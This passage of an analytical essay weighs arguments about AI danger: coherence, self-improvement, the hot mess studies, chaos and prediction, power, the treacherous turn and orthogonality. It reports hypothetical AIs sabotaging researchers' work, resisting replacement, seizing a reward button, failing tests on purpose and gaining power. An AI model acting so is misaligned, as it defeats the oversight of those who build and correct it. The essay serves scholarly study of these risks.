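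That agent avoids the sure loss, yet it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. On a single scale of value, the music job could not equal both the better-paid and the worse-paid law job. A defender might answer that once the agent has given up the better-paid law job, it acts as if it ranked music above the worse-paid one, so its choices begin to look like a maximiser's. But this ranking comes from the order of the offers. If the agent had started with the music job and the trader had offered the worse-paid law job first, the agent could have taken it.

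Gaps in preferences like this would matter for safety, because an agent with no preference between running for another year and shutting down today has no reason to give anything up for either. If engineers could build that gap into a machine, the threat of sure losses would not by itself give the machine a reason to close it.

### Whether a machine would bother

Removing a weakness also takes resources. Omohundro allows for this, saying that a self-improving system will want to eliminate its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Suppose a weakness loses a machine 3 coins a year, and finding and fixing it would take 1,000 coins' worth of computing. A machine that expected to run for ten years would do better to leave the weakness alone. An agent that uses its resources sensibly will therefore keep some of its inconsistencies. Removing all of them would take a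 great deal of computing, since someone might offer any of an unlimited number of bets, and consistent probabilities also require logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

Inconsistent preferences may do no harm if nobody exploits them. Most people have some, and they rarely meet a trader who knows exactly which swaps to offer. If they do, they can notice that they are losing money and stop trading.

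Omohundro's considered view is more modest than talk of perfect rationality suggests. In the abstract of his paper, posted on his website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he says that systems will strive for their actions to "approximate rational economic behavior". In later work, he discusses how limited computing power affects rational systems. Machines able to redesign themselves would plausibly become more consistent where inconsistency greatly hindered their goals. How far they would go depends on the benefits of greater consistency and the resources needed to achieve it, and we can't work those out from a theorem about perfect agents.

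### Any behaviour maximises something

Step 4 also depends on what a utility function can assign values to. If it can assign them to whole histories, including every action the agent takes, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, the agent that lost 3 coins maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those three swaps and 0 to every other history. A similar function can be built for a robot that bumps into walls or a program that prints random-looking letters.

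On this reading, "a superintelligence will act as if it maximises expected utility" is true but rules nothing out, so it doesn't imply that the machine will guard its goal or collect resources. It rules out some behaviour only if we limit what the machine can value, for example to how many coins it ends up with. The circular trader then does badly, so the money pump is some reason to avoid circular preferences. But a coherence argument cannot show that a machine will value outcomes of that kind, because it takes the agent's values as given.

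Someone equivocates between the two readings if they prove that every agent maximises utility in the broad sense, then predict the behaviour of an agent that maximises the amount of something in the world.

Customers pay for outcomes, which gives defenders a better reason to expect machines that pursue them. A company wants a system that fixes the software or wins the contract, and it trains the system on whether it succeeds. This argument doesn't depend on money pumps, but it is a factual claim about what training produces, and it could turn out to be wrong.

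### Competence without perfection

The defenders' main reply is that the danger argument never needed a perfectly rational machine. D1 requires a machine that would win a conflict with humanity, and D3 requires one that pursues its goal well enough for the conflict to occur. Deep Blue made mistakes and lost a game to Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it won the match. People have driven many species to extinction without having consistent preferences.

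In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argues that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment than how coherent it is, because too much influence will kill us if it is directed at an outcome we did not get to choose.

The danger argument is not incoherent just because no machine can be perfectly rational, since it needs only approximate rationality. But this weaker assumption also supports a weaker conclusion. Some of the most extreme predictions come from taking maximisation literally. For example, a cleaning robot whose only goal is to remove the dust from one room might use a large share of the world's resources to keep checking its work. A perfect maximiser with no other values would use whatever resources it could to raise the probability of a clean room from 99.99% to 99.999%, while a machine that is only roughly goal-directed might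 stop at 99%.

How dangerous such a machine would be depends on its goal, how persistently it pursues that goal, and what else it values. Instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead agents to seek the same means, can also hold for an imperfect agent, but less reliably, and D3 becomes a matter of degree.

### Why a rational machine might refuse to improve itself

Steps 1 and 2 of Omohundro's argument give a machine reasons both for and against improving itself. It would gain from becoming more capable, but it might lose everything it cares about if the more capable version had a different goal. Omohundro expects the machine to go ahead carefully. The law professor Peter Salib thinks it would probably stop.

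In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024; earlier version posted May 2023), Salib accepts the danger argument's premises, and also that "alignment", making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. He argues that if these claims give humans a reason to fear an AI more capable than they are, they also give an AI a reason to fear a more capable successor. By "fear" and "want", he means only that a goal-directed system would act as if it had such states.

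He considers several ways in which a machine, AI1, might try to make a safe successor, AI2. Suppose AI1 makes paper clips:

- If AI1 builds AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may take apart the hardware that AI1 runs on.
- If AI1 copies its own goal into AI2, and the goal is "maximise the paper clips that I make", it has created a rival.
- If AI1 trains AI2 on exactly the same reward signal, AI2 may still learn to value something else.

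The last case depends on "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with its reward in training. AI1 may have come to value bending metal because that was how it earned its reward. AI2 might discover that casting metal makes more paper clips and come to value casting. AI1 would then have built a machine that uses up metal in a way AI1 considers worthless.

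Salib gives the example of an AI that researchers trained to open chests with keys, rewarding it only for opening chests. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Salib argues that a machine's behavior would depend on which of three abilities it gains first: seeing the risk, improving itself, or aligning its successors. He expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly the human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

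If alignment were easier than self-improvement, machines would not need to pause. Salib thinks this would be good news too, because people can already improve AI and so should be able to solve the easier problem soon.

### Is the argument at war with itself?

Salib has found a real tension, but not a contradiction. Whether a rational machine builds a successor depends on how likely it is to achieve its goal without one. Suppose the machine expects a 10% chance of achieving its goal if it stays as it is, perhaps because its owners will soon replace it. A successor would have a 30% chance of keeping that goal and, if it did, a 90% chance of achieving it. Building the successor would therefore give the machine a 27% chance of having its goal achieved, so an expected-utility maximiser would build it. If the chance without a successor were 50%, it would refuse.

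Salib himself gives a reason to expect the first case. He notes that people who develop better models are likely to stop running the obsolete ones, and argues from this that AIs would want to hold back human research. But a machine that expected its owners to retire it next year would have little to lose by building a successor that might share its goal.

Some improvements also carry much less risk than training a new mind. A machine could run on faster chips, make temporary copies of itself, or build narrow tools. Salib replies that copies with self-centred goals would become rivals, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. He adds that faster hardware might require a chip factory, which people would probably notice. These are reasons for caution, but they don't apply equally to every upgrade. A slightly better search tool, for example, is unlikely to change the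 machine's final goal. Machines with the simplest goals might also find it easiest to check that a successor had kept them. If so, Salib's argument would apply most strongly to machines with more complicated goals.

The machine may also solve the problem of aligning its successors. Salib accepts that it could then improve itself without putting its own goals at risk. This would restart the explosion without making it any safer for humans, because the successors would share the machine's goals, not ours. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws the same distinction, saying that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways we would like.

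The simplest reply is that companies use AI to build better AI whatever the AI's goals, as Anthropic already does, so nobody has to persuade a model that its successor will share its goals. Salib concedes that humans could push AI to superhuman levels directly. In a footnote, he says that AI systems people use as tools to improve AI are a serious danger but fall outside his argument. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the version of the growth argument that Chan and colleagues defend, in which AI supplies research labour inside a company.

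Salib answers that AIs might resist. There would be few of them at first, and they might be able to cooperate by showing one another their code. They could then corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to researchers' programs, or produce false results that led to dead ends. If this worked, it might well slow the explosion. But it offers little reassurance about the danger argument, because it requires machines that secretly sabotage their makers and get away with it.

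Reluctance might also disappear through selection. Suppose nine out of ten systems refuse to build successors and the tenth agrees. The next generation will come from the tenth. If its successors inherit its willingness, refusals will become rare, no matter how good the reasons for them were.

### Proving that a successor can be trusted

The problem of trusting a successor can be stated precisely in mathematical logic. Suppose a machine reasons from fixed axioms and takes an action only after proving that the action serves its goal. (The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program roughly like this, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.) Suppose also that the machine is trying to build a faster successor with the same axioms and rule.

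1. Before building it, the machine must prove that the successor's actions will serve the goal.
2. It can't work out all these actions in advance. If it could, it would hardly need a successor.
3. It therefore needs a general guarantee: whenever the successor proves that an action serves the goal, the action really does serve it.
4. Since the successor uses the same axioms, this amounts to proving that whatever those axioms can prove about its actions is true.

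The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why step 4 fails. A system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. A consistent machine can therefore guarantee the successor's conclusions only where its own axioms already prove them, so it can't give the general guarantee.

The machine could give its successor weaker axioms that it can prove reliable, but the successor would have to give its own successor weaker axioms still. A machine that started with 49 layers of axioms, each of which could be used to prove the layers below it reliable, could approve 49 generations, and the last machine could approve no successor. This descending chain ends, as in Alexander's proof. Researchers call a machine that could keep approving successors like itself a "tiling agent", because each generation repeats the pattern like tiles on a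 floor.

As an objection to the intelligence explosion, this has the same weakness as Alexander's theorem. It applies to a machine that requires proof, and nobody has to build one. Engineers release software they have tested but not proved correct. An expected-utility maximiser wouldn't require proof either, because it weighs probabilities, and a 99% chance of a much more capable successor that shares its goals would usually be worth taking.

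Small risks do add up over many generations, though. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the original goal, the chance that the goal survives 49 generations is about 61%. With a 0.1% chance per generation, it is about 95%. A machine that cared about the distant future would therefore need very reliable tests, and so would a company that used each model to help build and check the next.

### Whether more capable systems are more coherent

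Evidence could settle much of this dispute. If capable systems naturally become more consistent in pursuing goals, Omohundro's prediction gains support whether or not his argument for it works. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspects the opposite. He argued that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint, and that it should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

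He tested it with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function could account for an entity's behaviour. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and nobody ranked both qualities. In every category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank lower for coherence.

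Anthropic describes the people Sohl-Dickstein surveyed as experts, while Jakub describes them as Sohl-Dickstein's friends. Either way, the survey measured the opinions of 11 raters. Those opinions may also reflect how much an entity does. An insect has few opportunities to contradict itself, while a government makes thousands of decisions a year and newspapers report the inconsistent ones.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), Sohl-Dickstein and several colleagues measured models' errors instead of relying on opinions. They gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the scatter around that average. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance, so it runs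 from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when every mistake is inconsistent.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models, which range up to 32 billion parameters. All of these date from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to the prospect of disconnection. They found that:

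- Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even for repeated attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with little difference in accuracy.
- Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions their remaining errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions the errors stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though the trend was noisy.
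- In a simpler experiment, they trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The models learned where to go faster than they learned to keep a steady course.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably be inconsistent. They expect some failures to resemble industrial accidents, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

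### What the coherence measurements can tell us

Error-incoherence is a share of the errors, so it can rise while the errors become rarer. One of the formulas that Hägele and colleagues use, based on squared differences, makes this easy to see for a single question asked 30 times:

| Answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| The same wrong answer 30 times | 0 |
| Right 15 times, the same wrong answer 15 times | 0.5 |
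| Right 29 times, wrong once | 0.97 |

The most reliable model in the table has the most incoherent errors. This might explain part of the result for hard questions, because a larger model that starts to answer correctly where a smaller one was always wrong will score as more incoherent. It doesn't explain the result for longer reasoning, because accuracy fell or barely changed there.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent, and the critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this would be a much better position to be in. He also expects measurements of this kind to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

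He is right that low bias is good news if the tests cover the behaviour we care about. But the critic also objects that the study largely assumes models are not deceptive. A model that gave the right answers in tests but pursued another goal elsewhere would show little bias in the tests.

One commenter on the “Hot Mess” critique finds it implausible because AI companies are competing to build systems that stay coherent over increasingly long tasks. METR's time horizons have grown, but that is compatible with failures becoming more random. A new model might fail at a tenth of hour-long tasks where the old one failed at half, and its failures might still be more random. The fall in failures matters more for the danger argument, because a machine that usually carries out a long plan can do a lot of harm even if its occasional failures are random.

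*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, because a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the particular models would fit the results equally well. One possible hypothesis is that answers become scattered when a question is too hard for whoever is answering. This happens to people too, yet many of them pursue careers and feuds for decades. Inconsistent answers to chemistry questions may therefore reveal little about whether a system has stable goals.

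Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence to last. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that some rule takes it from each state to the next, and almost none of the possible rules would make it steadily optimise one fixed quantity. They conclude that nobody should expect AI to act as an optimiser without considerable effort. But companies are making that effort, and people can deliberately build systems that are rare among the possible ones. Programmers have written good chess programs, for example, even though almost no possible program plays chess well.

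Variance may also be easier to remove than bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, to about a thirty-second with 32 answers, while bias did not change. They point out that a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. But it could still compare 32 plans before acting on one, and a research system can repeat many of its experiments. Incoherence of this kind would therefore slow an intelligence explosion more than prevent one.

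Their clearest concession is about goals. They believe their tasks had no significant gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models became more capable, because the models would get better at pursuing the wrong target. The danger argument is about this case, which their experiments did not test.

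## Whether the argument needs an all-knowing machine

A perfectly rational machine could still be badly informed. An expected-utility maximiser acts on its own probabilities, and if those are wrong, it can choose consistently and still fail. Some critics therefore think the danger argument has to idealise the machine's knowledge as well as its rationality. They say a machine would have to know nearly everything to be sure of beating humanity, and that no finite machine could know that much.

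"Omniscience" can mean at least three abilities, and a machine could have one without the others:

- Knowledge of all facts. The machine knows, for example, how many coins are in every drawer on Earth.
- Logical omniscience. Given the rules of chess, the machine knows at once whether White can force a win, because the answer follows from the rules.
- Perfect prediction. The machine knows next year's weather and what everyone will say tomorrow.

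None of the six premises mentions any of these, and the growth argument conflicts with logical omniscience. A machine that had already drawn every conclusion from what it knew would gain nothing from improving its algorithms or running on faster chips. The growth argument doesn't assume knowledge of all facts either, since AI research relies on experiments whose results researchers can't work out in advance.

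The remaining premise, D1, is that a superintelligence would prevail in a conflict with humanity. Winning a contest doesn't generally require omniscience. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though it couldn't compute whether White can force a win, which is still unknown, or predict his next move with certainty. But chess is a small, closed domain, and a critic can fairly ask whether humanity would be as easy to beat.

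### Knowing everything that follows

Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a digit of π. If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from ordinary arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit and sensibly gives it a 10% chance of being a 7 therefore breaks the laws of probability. I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950, before he wrote about the intelligence explosion.

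We can find out how a coin landed only by looking, but we find an unknown digit of π mainly by thinking. Probability theory handles the first kind of ignorance well. It has no rules for the second, because it assumes we have already worked out everything that follows from what we know.

No finite machine can work out everything that follows from even simple axioms, because they have infinitely many consequences. Nor can a machine work out every answer on request. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine that could tell whether any given claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic could also tell whether any given program stops, so no such machine can exist.

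### What AIXI knows

The theoretical agent AIXI, which Marcus Hutter designed, has logical omniscience but neither of the other abilities. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Shorter programs get more weight, with each extra bit halving it, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
2. It discards programs that conflict with what it has observed so far.
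3. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn on average across the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose AIXI has seen 1, 1, 1 and only two programs fit that sequence. "Always print 1" is 5 bits long, and "print 1 three times, then 0" is 9 bits long. The shorter program gets 16 times as much weight, so AIXI assigns a 94% chance to the next symbol being 1.

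AIXI starts with no information about its surroundings, and it can't predict a fair coin any better than we can. It is impossible to build because it would have to check infinitely many programs. Some of these run forever without printing anything, and Turing's result implies that no machine can always detect which ones do.

Theorists find AIXI useful because they can prove things about it, but whether a result applies to real machines depends on how much it relies on unlimited computation. Suppose AIXI gets its reward whenever a person presses a button. If AIXI learned that it could safely take the button and press it itself, it would, because that would earn more reward. This reasoning uses hardly any of AIXI's power, so a much weaker machine with the same aim could follow it.

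A real machine might not find a way to take the button, even if one exists. AIXI never overlooks a good plan because it considers all possible plans, whereas a real machine can examine only a tiny fraction of them.

### Reasoning with limited time

Critics could go further and argue that "a very good but limited reasoner" may have no clear meaning if the only exact theory of good reasoning describes machines that cannot exist.

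Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a claim a 50% chance must buy or sell its share for 50 cents. Suppose the reasoner prices every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell it a share for each digit. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would gain about 40 cents a share on average for as long as the reasoner kept its price. To stop losing money, the reasoner must move its price towards 10 cents.

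"Logical Induction" defines a logical inductor as, roughly, a reasoner from which no trader could make unlimited profits while working within reasonable computing limits and risking only a finite amount. This is a weaker version of the coherence argument's demand that an agent never accept a sure loss. A logical inductor may lose to a trader who has done an impossible amount of calculation, but it must eventually stop losing to traders who exploit patterns it could have found itself.

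They also describe an algorithm that meets this standard and could run on a computer. It learns to recognise many mathematical patterns long before it can prove them, and in the limit it predicts at least as well as the ideal predictor that AIXI relies on. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors give a high probability to their own later conclusions. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, although it does stop a machine from proving its own axioms trustworthy.

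Garrabrant and colleagues' account of good reasoning answers the charge of incoherence well, because it is precise and doesn't assume omniscience. It is much less informative about machines that anyone might build. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, which could be very long, so they wouldn't help a machine that had to win a conflict this year.

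### How far ahead a machine could see

The hope of perfect prediction goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and was uncertain of nothing. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that no machine in our universe could predict perfectly, however intelligent it was, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that small measurement errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, are good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual climate.

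Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown to 1,000 units. The starting error then determines how long the forecast lasts:

| Starting error | Useful for about |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 days |
| 0.001 units | 20 days |
| 0.000001 units | 30 days |

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A forecast that lasted a year would need measurements about 10^107 times more precise than those in the top row.

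Physics also limits precision. Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified pinball table with three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart. Any error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. If we knew the position to within the width of an atom, the error would reach 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and we could no longer say whether the ball would hit the next bumper. If we knew it to within a tenth of a millimetre, we would lose track after three or four bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely therefore lets us predict eight or nine more bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents us from doing much better.

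People may be partly chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole does. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. That would make us harder to manipulate. It would also make a brain much harder to emulate on a computer, which would weaken one of Chalmers's two arguments that human-level AI will arrive.

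Chaos does rule out some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a "box" says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This sets off a chain of events that the AI planned from the start and that no human could follow. Such a plan would require near-perfect prediction.

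### Steering and having an edge

But a good planner would avoid plans that depend on predicting unpredictable events. Heninger points out that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the bumpers. They catch it with the flippers and send it up the same ramp repeatedly, because they can predict what it will do there. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly expects a capable AI to choose plans that don't require impossible predictions.

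Someone who can act repeatedly also doesn't need to see as far ahead. Suppose a car is 1 cm off course and the error doubles every second. A driver with closed eyes will be about 10 metres off course after ten seconds. A driver who looks every second and steers back to within 1 cm will never be more than 2 cm off. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* makes the general point that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts.

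This reply works best for a machine that already has some control. The AI in the box can't keep correcting its plan if it gets only one remark, so chaos limits it more than it limits an AI that runs a company's computers.

The machine's opponents face the same uncertainty. If neither side can forecast the weather a month ahead, that limit gives neither an advantage. A good poker player can win without knowing which card will come next, by judging the odds better than the others at the table. A player with a 55% chance of winning each of a series of equal, even-money bets has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and about a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

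Even with a small edge, the player in this comparison has a 45% chance of losing everything if they have to stake it all on one bet. An AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get another attempt, because people would probably shut it down. It would need either a large advantage or a way of taking many small steps, surviving any that failed. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do, but argues that it could still outsmart humanity and take over. That depends on how large its advantage would be in the contests that matter.

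Heninger and Johnson say that a superintelligence could do little better than us at tasks we already do almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or at tasks that nobody could do well. They have no doubt that it could do much better than us at many other tasks. D1 requires that enough of those tasks bring power.

### From intelligence to power

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that people who expect AI to take over tend to confuse intelligence with power. Patel observes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most intelligent people don't rule anything, since "the physicists are not running the world". A political leader has power because millions of people accept the government as legitimate, and could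 lose that power without becoming less intelligent.

Everitt and colleagues rely on the broad definition of intelligence to defend D1, but the evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent comes mostly from coding, mathematics and science, so it concerns the narrower kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, propose replacing "intelligence" with two notions, capability and power, where power is the ability to modify one's environment. They compare AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use it. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they say that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it. An AI that has rewritten its own code to run twice as fast has no more money, passwords or legal authority than before. For this reason they don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence,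 though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

*AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it. Part of the reason is that human intelligence includes the use of tools, and AI is one of our tools. According to the paper, there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this and five of the paper's other theses.

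Their definition can't settle who would win a conflict. A beginner who plays whatever move a chess engine recommends will play as well as the engine, but the engine is choosing the moves. People with AI could match a hostile AI only if the AI helping them was nearly as capable and reliably on their side, and whether it would be is an empirical question.

An AI might also get around external limits, because people can grant it what it lacks. There are three obvious ways for it to gain power:

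- Persuasion. If power comes from authority and trust, as Patel says, an AI could gain it by being useful enough that people let it make more and more decisions.
- Money. An AI that forecast slightly better than other investors could buy computing power and hire people. At 25% a year, a million dollars would take about 31 years to become a billion, so this would be slow unless the advantage were large. It would also be fragile, because a court can freeze a bank account.
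- Technology. An AI that invented a better weapon or a way into other people's computers could change the balance of power without anyone's trust, though it would still need someone or something to build the weapon.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that there is no reason to expect that evolution made us the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that AI will improve the tools and training.

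These predictions are falsifiable, which counts in their favour, and there may already be evidence against the one about forecasting. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes meetings with people who say their AI forecasters are beating prediction markets, and one who claims to be beating the stock market by 25%. These are anecdotes, and people who lost money are less likely to talk about it. But a forecasting advantage large enough to make money would weaken the case that humans are already near the limit of forecasting ability.

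Having many capable minds may matter more than individual genius. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. He concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and thinks this more likely than a single AI outthinking us all. A commenter replies that thousands of nearly identical copies of one very capable AI could work together towards their own goals. If so, Patel's example supports D1, because the copies would have the advantage of numbers that Britain had and Trevithick lacked.

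Society's slow adoption of AI may not protect us from such a group. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in a May 2026 post that their case for slow economic change doesn't cover misuse, because "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They meant people who attack others with AI, but the same applies to an AI that acts on its own, so their best argument against rapid economic change is a weak argument against D1. To answer D1, they rely instead on society's defences and on keeping AI under control, which they don't think is particularly hard. Some of their disagreement with defenders also concerns more distant systems. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with people from the other camp, Kapoor (2025) says that AI is mostly a normal technology before any strong AGI exists.

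An AI could gain great power without humans losing theirs. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers on this subject have mostly tried to show that AI might seize vast power, and have paid less attention to whether humans would lose power as a result. Humans could keep much of their power if the AI's goals didn't conflict with theirs. The danger argument therefore needs D3, the claim that most goals would conflict with ours, here as well as D1.

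### Abilities that save the argument

Another reply to the danger argument is that engineers could keep an AI in a closed environment, give it many chances to misbehave, and release it only if it never did. Bostrom answers that a hostile AI might realise its makers were testing it, behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and then act on its real goal. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

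John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's argument to a reply in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good God probably doesn't exist, because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose. "Sceptical theists" reply that God may have purposes beyond our understanding, so we can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't conclude that an AI is safe just because it seems safe, since it may be able to plan further ahead than we can.

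Bostrom says an AI might hide its abilities and fail tests on purpose. Danaher points out that, if so, IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was, for all we know, already superintelligent and biding its time. He says we could either call this absurd and abandon or revise the idea of a treacherous turn, or accept it and be even more frightened than Bostrom, perhaps enough to stop all AI research. He doesn't choose between these responses, and he says that legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive his criticism.

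A broader version of his charge is that defenders credit the machine with whatever ability saves their argument, so that no observation could ever count against it. The treacherous turn is only partly open to this. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile, and it passes a test that a safe AI would certainly pass:

| Chance that a hostile AI passes | Chance that the AI is hostile, after one pass | After five passes |
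|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% | under 1% |

(The last column assumes that the tests are independent. An AI that can fool one test may well be able to fool similar ones, and then five passes would tell us less.)

In the top row, the test gives no evidence either way, so a defender can't cite good behaviour as evidence of a plot. The 20% has to be based on something else, such as D2 and D3 or what we know about the AI's training. The treacherous-turn argument supports only the further claim that builders can't reliably check which goal they have given a machine. If that argument failed altogether, D1 to D3 would be unaffected, but we would have less reason to think disaster probable.

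Researchers can investigate whether we are in the top row or the bottom one. They can train an AI to hide a goal and see whether testers who don't know the goal can find it. They can also look for clumsy attempts at deception, which we would expect from AIs that had begun to deceive but weren't yet good at it. Watson is an easy case. Its engineers knew roughly what it could do, and nothing in its design suggested that it could plan for years, so "for all we know" exaggerates our ignorance of it.

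Danaher's charge is strongest where defenders argue that these checks would fail too. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment when an AI first thinks of deceiving us, and that programmers who were watching might catch it. But he suggests that the AI might quickly hide the thought and disguise its planning as some harmless process. To be sure of hiding from every check, an AI would have to know all the methods its makers might use, including those they hadn't invented yet. That comes close to requiring knowledge of all facts and perfect prediction, so here the critics are right that the argument needs an all-knowing machine. A defender can instead make the weaker claim that some hostile AIs would pass some tests. This doesn't require an all-knowing machine, but it means that better tests would reduce the danger.

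## Whether a superintelligence could keep any goal whatever

A machine that could outmatch humanity would be a danger only if its goals conflicted with ours. According to the orthogonality thesis (D2), they might, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world, including us, into paperclips. Many people find this hard to believe because they think anything clever enough to defeat humanity would notice that paperclips don't matter that much.

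In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this doubt into the most precise version of the equivocation charge. They argue that "intelligence" has one sense in the claim that a superintelligence would escape our control and another in the orthogonality thesis. If so, the two claims together do not show that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### What the thesis claims

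Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, and claims that nearly every point on it is a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding effective means to any given goal. For example, depending on which result it scores as a win, much the same search program can play ordinary chess or losing chess, in which players try to get rid of their own pieces.

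The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine whose goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a note that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that the name encourages a much stronger reading, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". A professional basketball player can be short, but height and skill at basketball are correlated, so most professionals are tall. Similarly, a superintelligence with a monstrous goal might be possible but very unlikely.

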